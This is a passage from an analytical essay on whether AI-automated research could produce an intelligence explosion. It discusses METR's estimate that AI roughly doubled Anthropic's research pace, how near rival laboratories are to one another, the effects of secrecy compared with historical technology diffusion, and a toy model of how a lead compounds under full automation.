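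*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent of this kind to a robot that helps with the apple harvest but reaches only the low branches. The first harvest goes much faster, but the robot can't repeat the gain until the tree grows or someone builds a taller robot. An intelligence explosion would require each harvest to fund a robot tall enough to make the next harvest larger. The contest concerns a very small model, though, and by March 2026 people had already searched it thoroughly for improvements, so AI might find easier gains in a laboratory's newer methods.

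Measuring the effect on a whole company requires measuring how quickly its models improve. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version of the report. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Using a threshold of exactly two made this small difference seem much more important than it was.

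The line mattered because Anthropic had tied an early warning to the speed of its research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's autumn assessment. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to hold about 15 interviews and examine Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the work. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in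 training computing power did not cause the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

If that means AI supplied 80% of the extra speed, then without AI, Anthropic's pace would have risen to about 1.2 times the old rate. This includes reinvested improvement, because earlier models helped to make the later ones, which scored higher.

The measurement still has serious weaknesses. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate general improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET),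 notes that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

Even if the doubling were certain, it would not settle the Engelbart dispute. If coding agents doubled the pace once, in late 2025, and later models added nothing, scores would rise along a steeper but straight line. If each new model also shortened the work on its successor, the line would keep bending upwards. The two cases are hard to tell apart from a year of noisy scores, much as a k of 0.9 could not be told from one of 1.1 using the three versions of NLS.

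There are some signs of acceleration. METR thinks AI's contribution grew over the year, and it found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that finding. Researchers told METR that AI mainly assisted them, so handing more of the work to AI could bring another gain. The best test will be whether Anthropic's pace rises well above 1.9 as Claude leads more of the research. If Claude's share doubled and the pace hardly changed, that would be good evidence for Hanson's view that the remaining work needs many small insights from elsewhere.

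### How close the other laboratories are

Hanson also expected improvements to spread before one project could get far ahead. Public ratings of AI models support this view so far. Stanford University's AI institute reports scores from a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which (Stanford HAI, 2026). In March 2026, Anthropic led with 1,503 points, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481. The ratings work like those in chess, so a 22-point lead means people should prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time. They should prefer it to the model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which scored 1,424, about 61% of the time.

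The lead can also change quickly. In *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*, dated September 7, 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 53 points each. By the end of the month, it ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Stanford HAI puts the best closed model 3.3% ahead of the best open one in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. The percentage is hard to interpret because chess-style ratings have an arbitrary zero. If it refers to the same ratings, the gap is about 48 points, which means people would prefer the closed model about 57% of the time. That gap is far smaller than the one Yudkowsky imagined between a self-improving AI and everything else.

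These comparisons cover only models that companies have released. METR found that Anthropic had trained three more models between July and October 2026 and was using unreleased models in its own research. This secrecy makes Anthropic resemble Hanson's imaginary UberTool much more than Engelbart's laboratory did. Rivals have internal models too, so one company's secret models don't show that it is ahead.

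Anthropic's redactions show that it thinks some of its methods are worth hiding. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up could give others a "roadmap" for going faster. Companies have commercial reasons to say this, but the concern would make little sense if every laboratory already knew the methods.

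A modern laboratory also benefits more from its own improvements than Engelbart's did. Yudkowsky thought that nearly all the progress Engelbart's team relied on came from outside. If METR is right, most of one company's speedup came from its own product, which weakens one of the main reasons to expect Engelbart's experience to repeat. METR's finding doesn't show that rivals gained less, because they build similar tools and can buy Anthropic's. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accounted for 4.5% of all public code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work.

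The difference between METR's 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers may not mean that Anthropic is pulling away. METR says that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. The comparison also leaves out the other companies' unreleased models.

### What secrecy could protect

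Britain once tried to protect its industrial lead by law. From 1718 Parliament penalised skilled workers who took their trades abroad, and from the 1770s it banned exports of cotton machinery. Samuel Slater, who had trained in a Derbyshire mill, memorised the design of Richard Arkwright's spinning machines and sailed to America in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had copies running in Rhode Island. Parliament lifted the restrictions on workers in 1824 and on machinery in 1843.

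Slater reproduced British textile machinery from memory, and English and Irby took what they had learned under Engelbart to Xerox. An AI researcher who changes employers can likewise carry a training method in their head. On this evidence, secrecy can delay the spread of ideas but probably can't stop it for long.

However, knowing how a machine works isn't always enough to benefit from it. The French had the spinning jenny too, but it rarely paid because their labour was cheap. In AI, the obstacle is more likely to be a lack of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. A small company that learned one of OpenAI's methods would still struggle to run the experiments needed to find the next one.

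Computing power is also concentrated. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Few others could spend as much. But there are several such companies, and some rent computing power to AI laboratories, so the concentration helps a small group get ahead of the rest of the world more than it helps one member get ahead of the others.

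A lead is worth more when the feedback loop is stronger. At the old pace, a laboratory six months behind is missing six months of progress. If the leader moves 1.9 times as fast, the same delay equals about 11 months of progress at the old pace. A short delay in copying can therefore become more valuable to the leader even if ideas leak as quickly as before.

Full automation could make the difference extreme. Suppose two laboratories have the same chips, and one automates its research ten and a half weeks before the other. The leader takes a month to double the quality of its software for the first time. If r is 0.7, it will have completed two doublings when its rival begins, so its software will be about four times as good. The gap will then narrow because each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is 3, the leader will have completed five doublings by then, so its software will be about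 32 times as good, and the next doubling will take only three days. The fact that laboratories are nearly equal is therefore good evidence for Hanson's view only while the loop remains weak.
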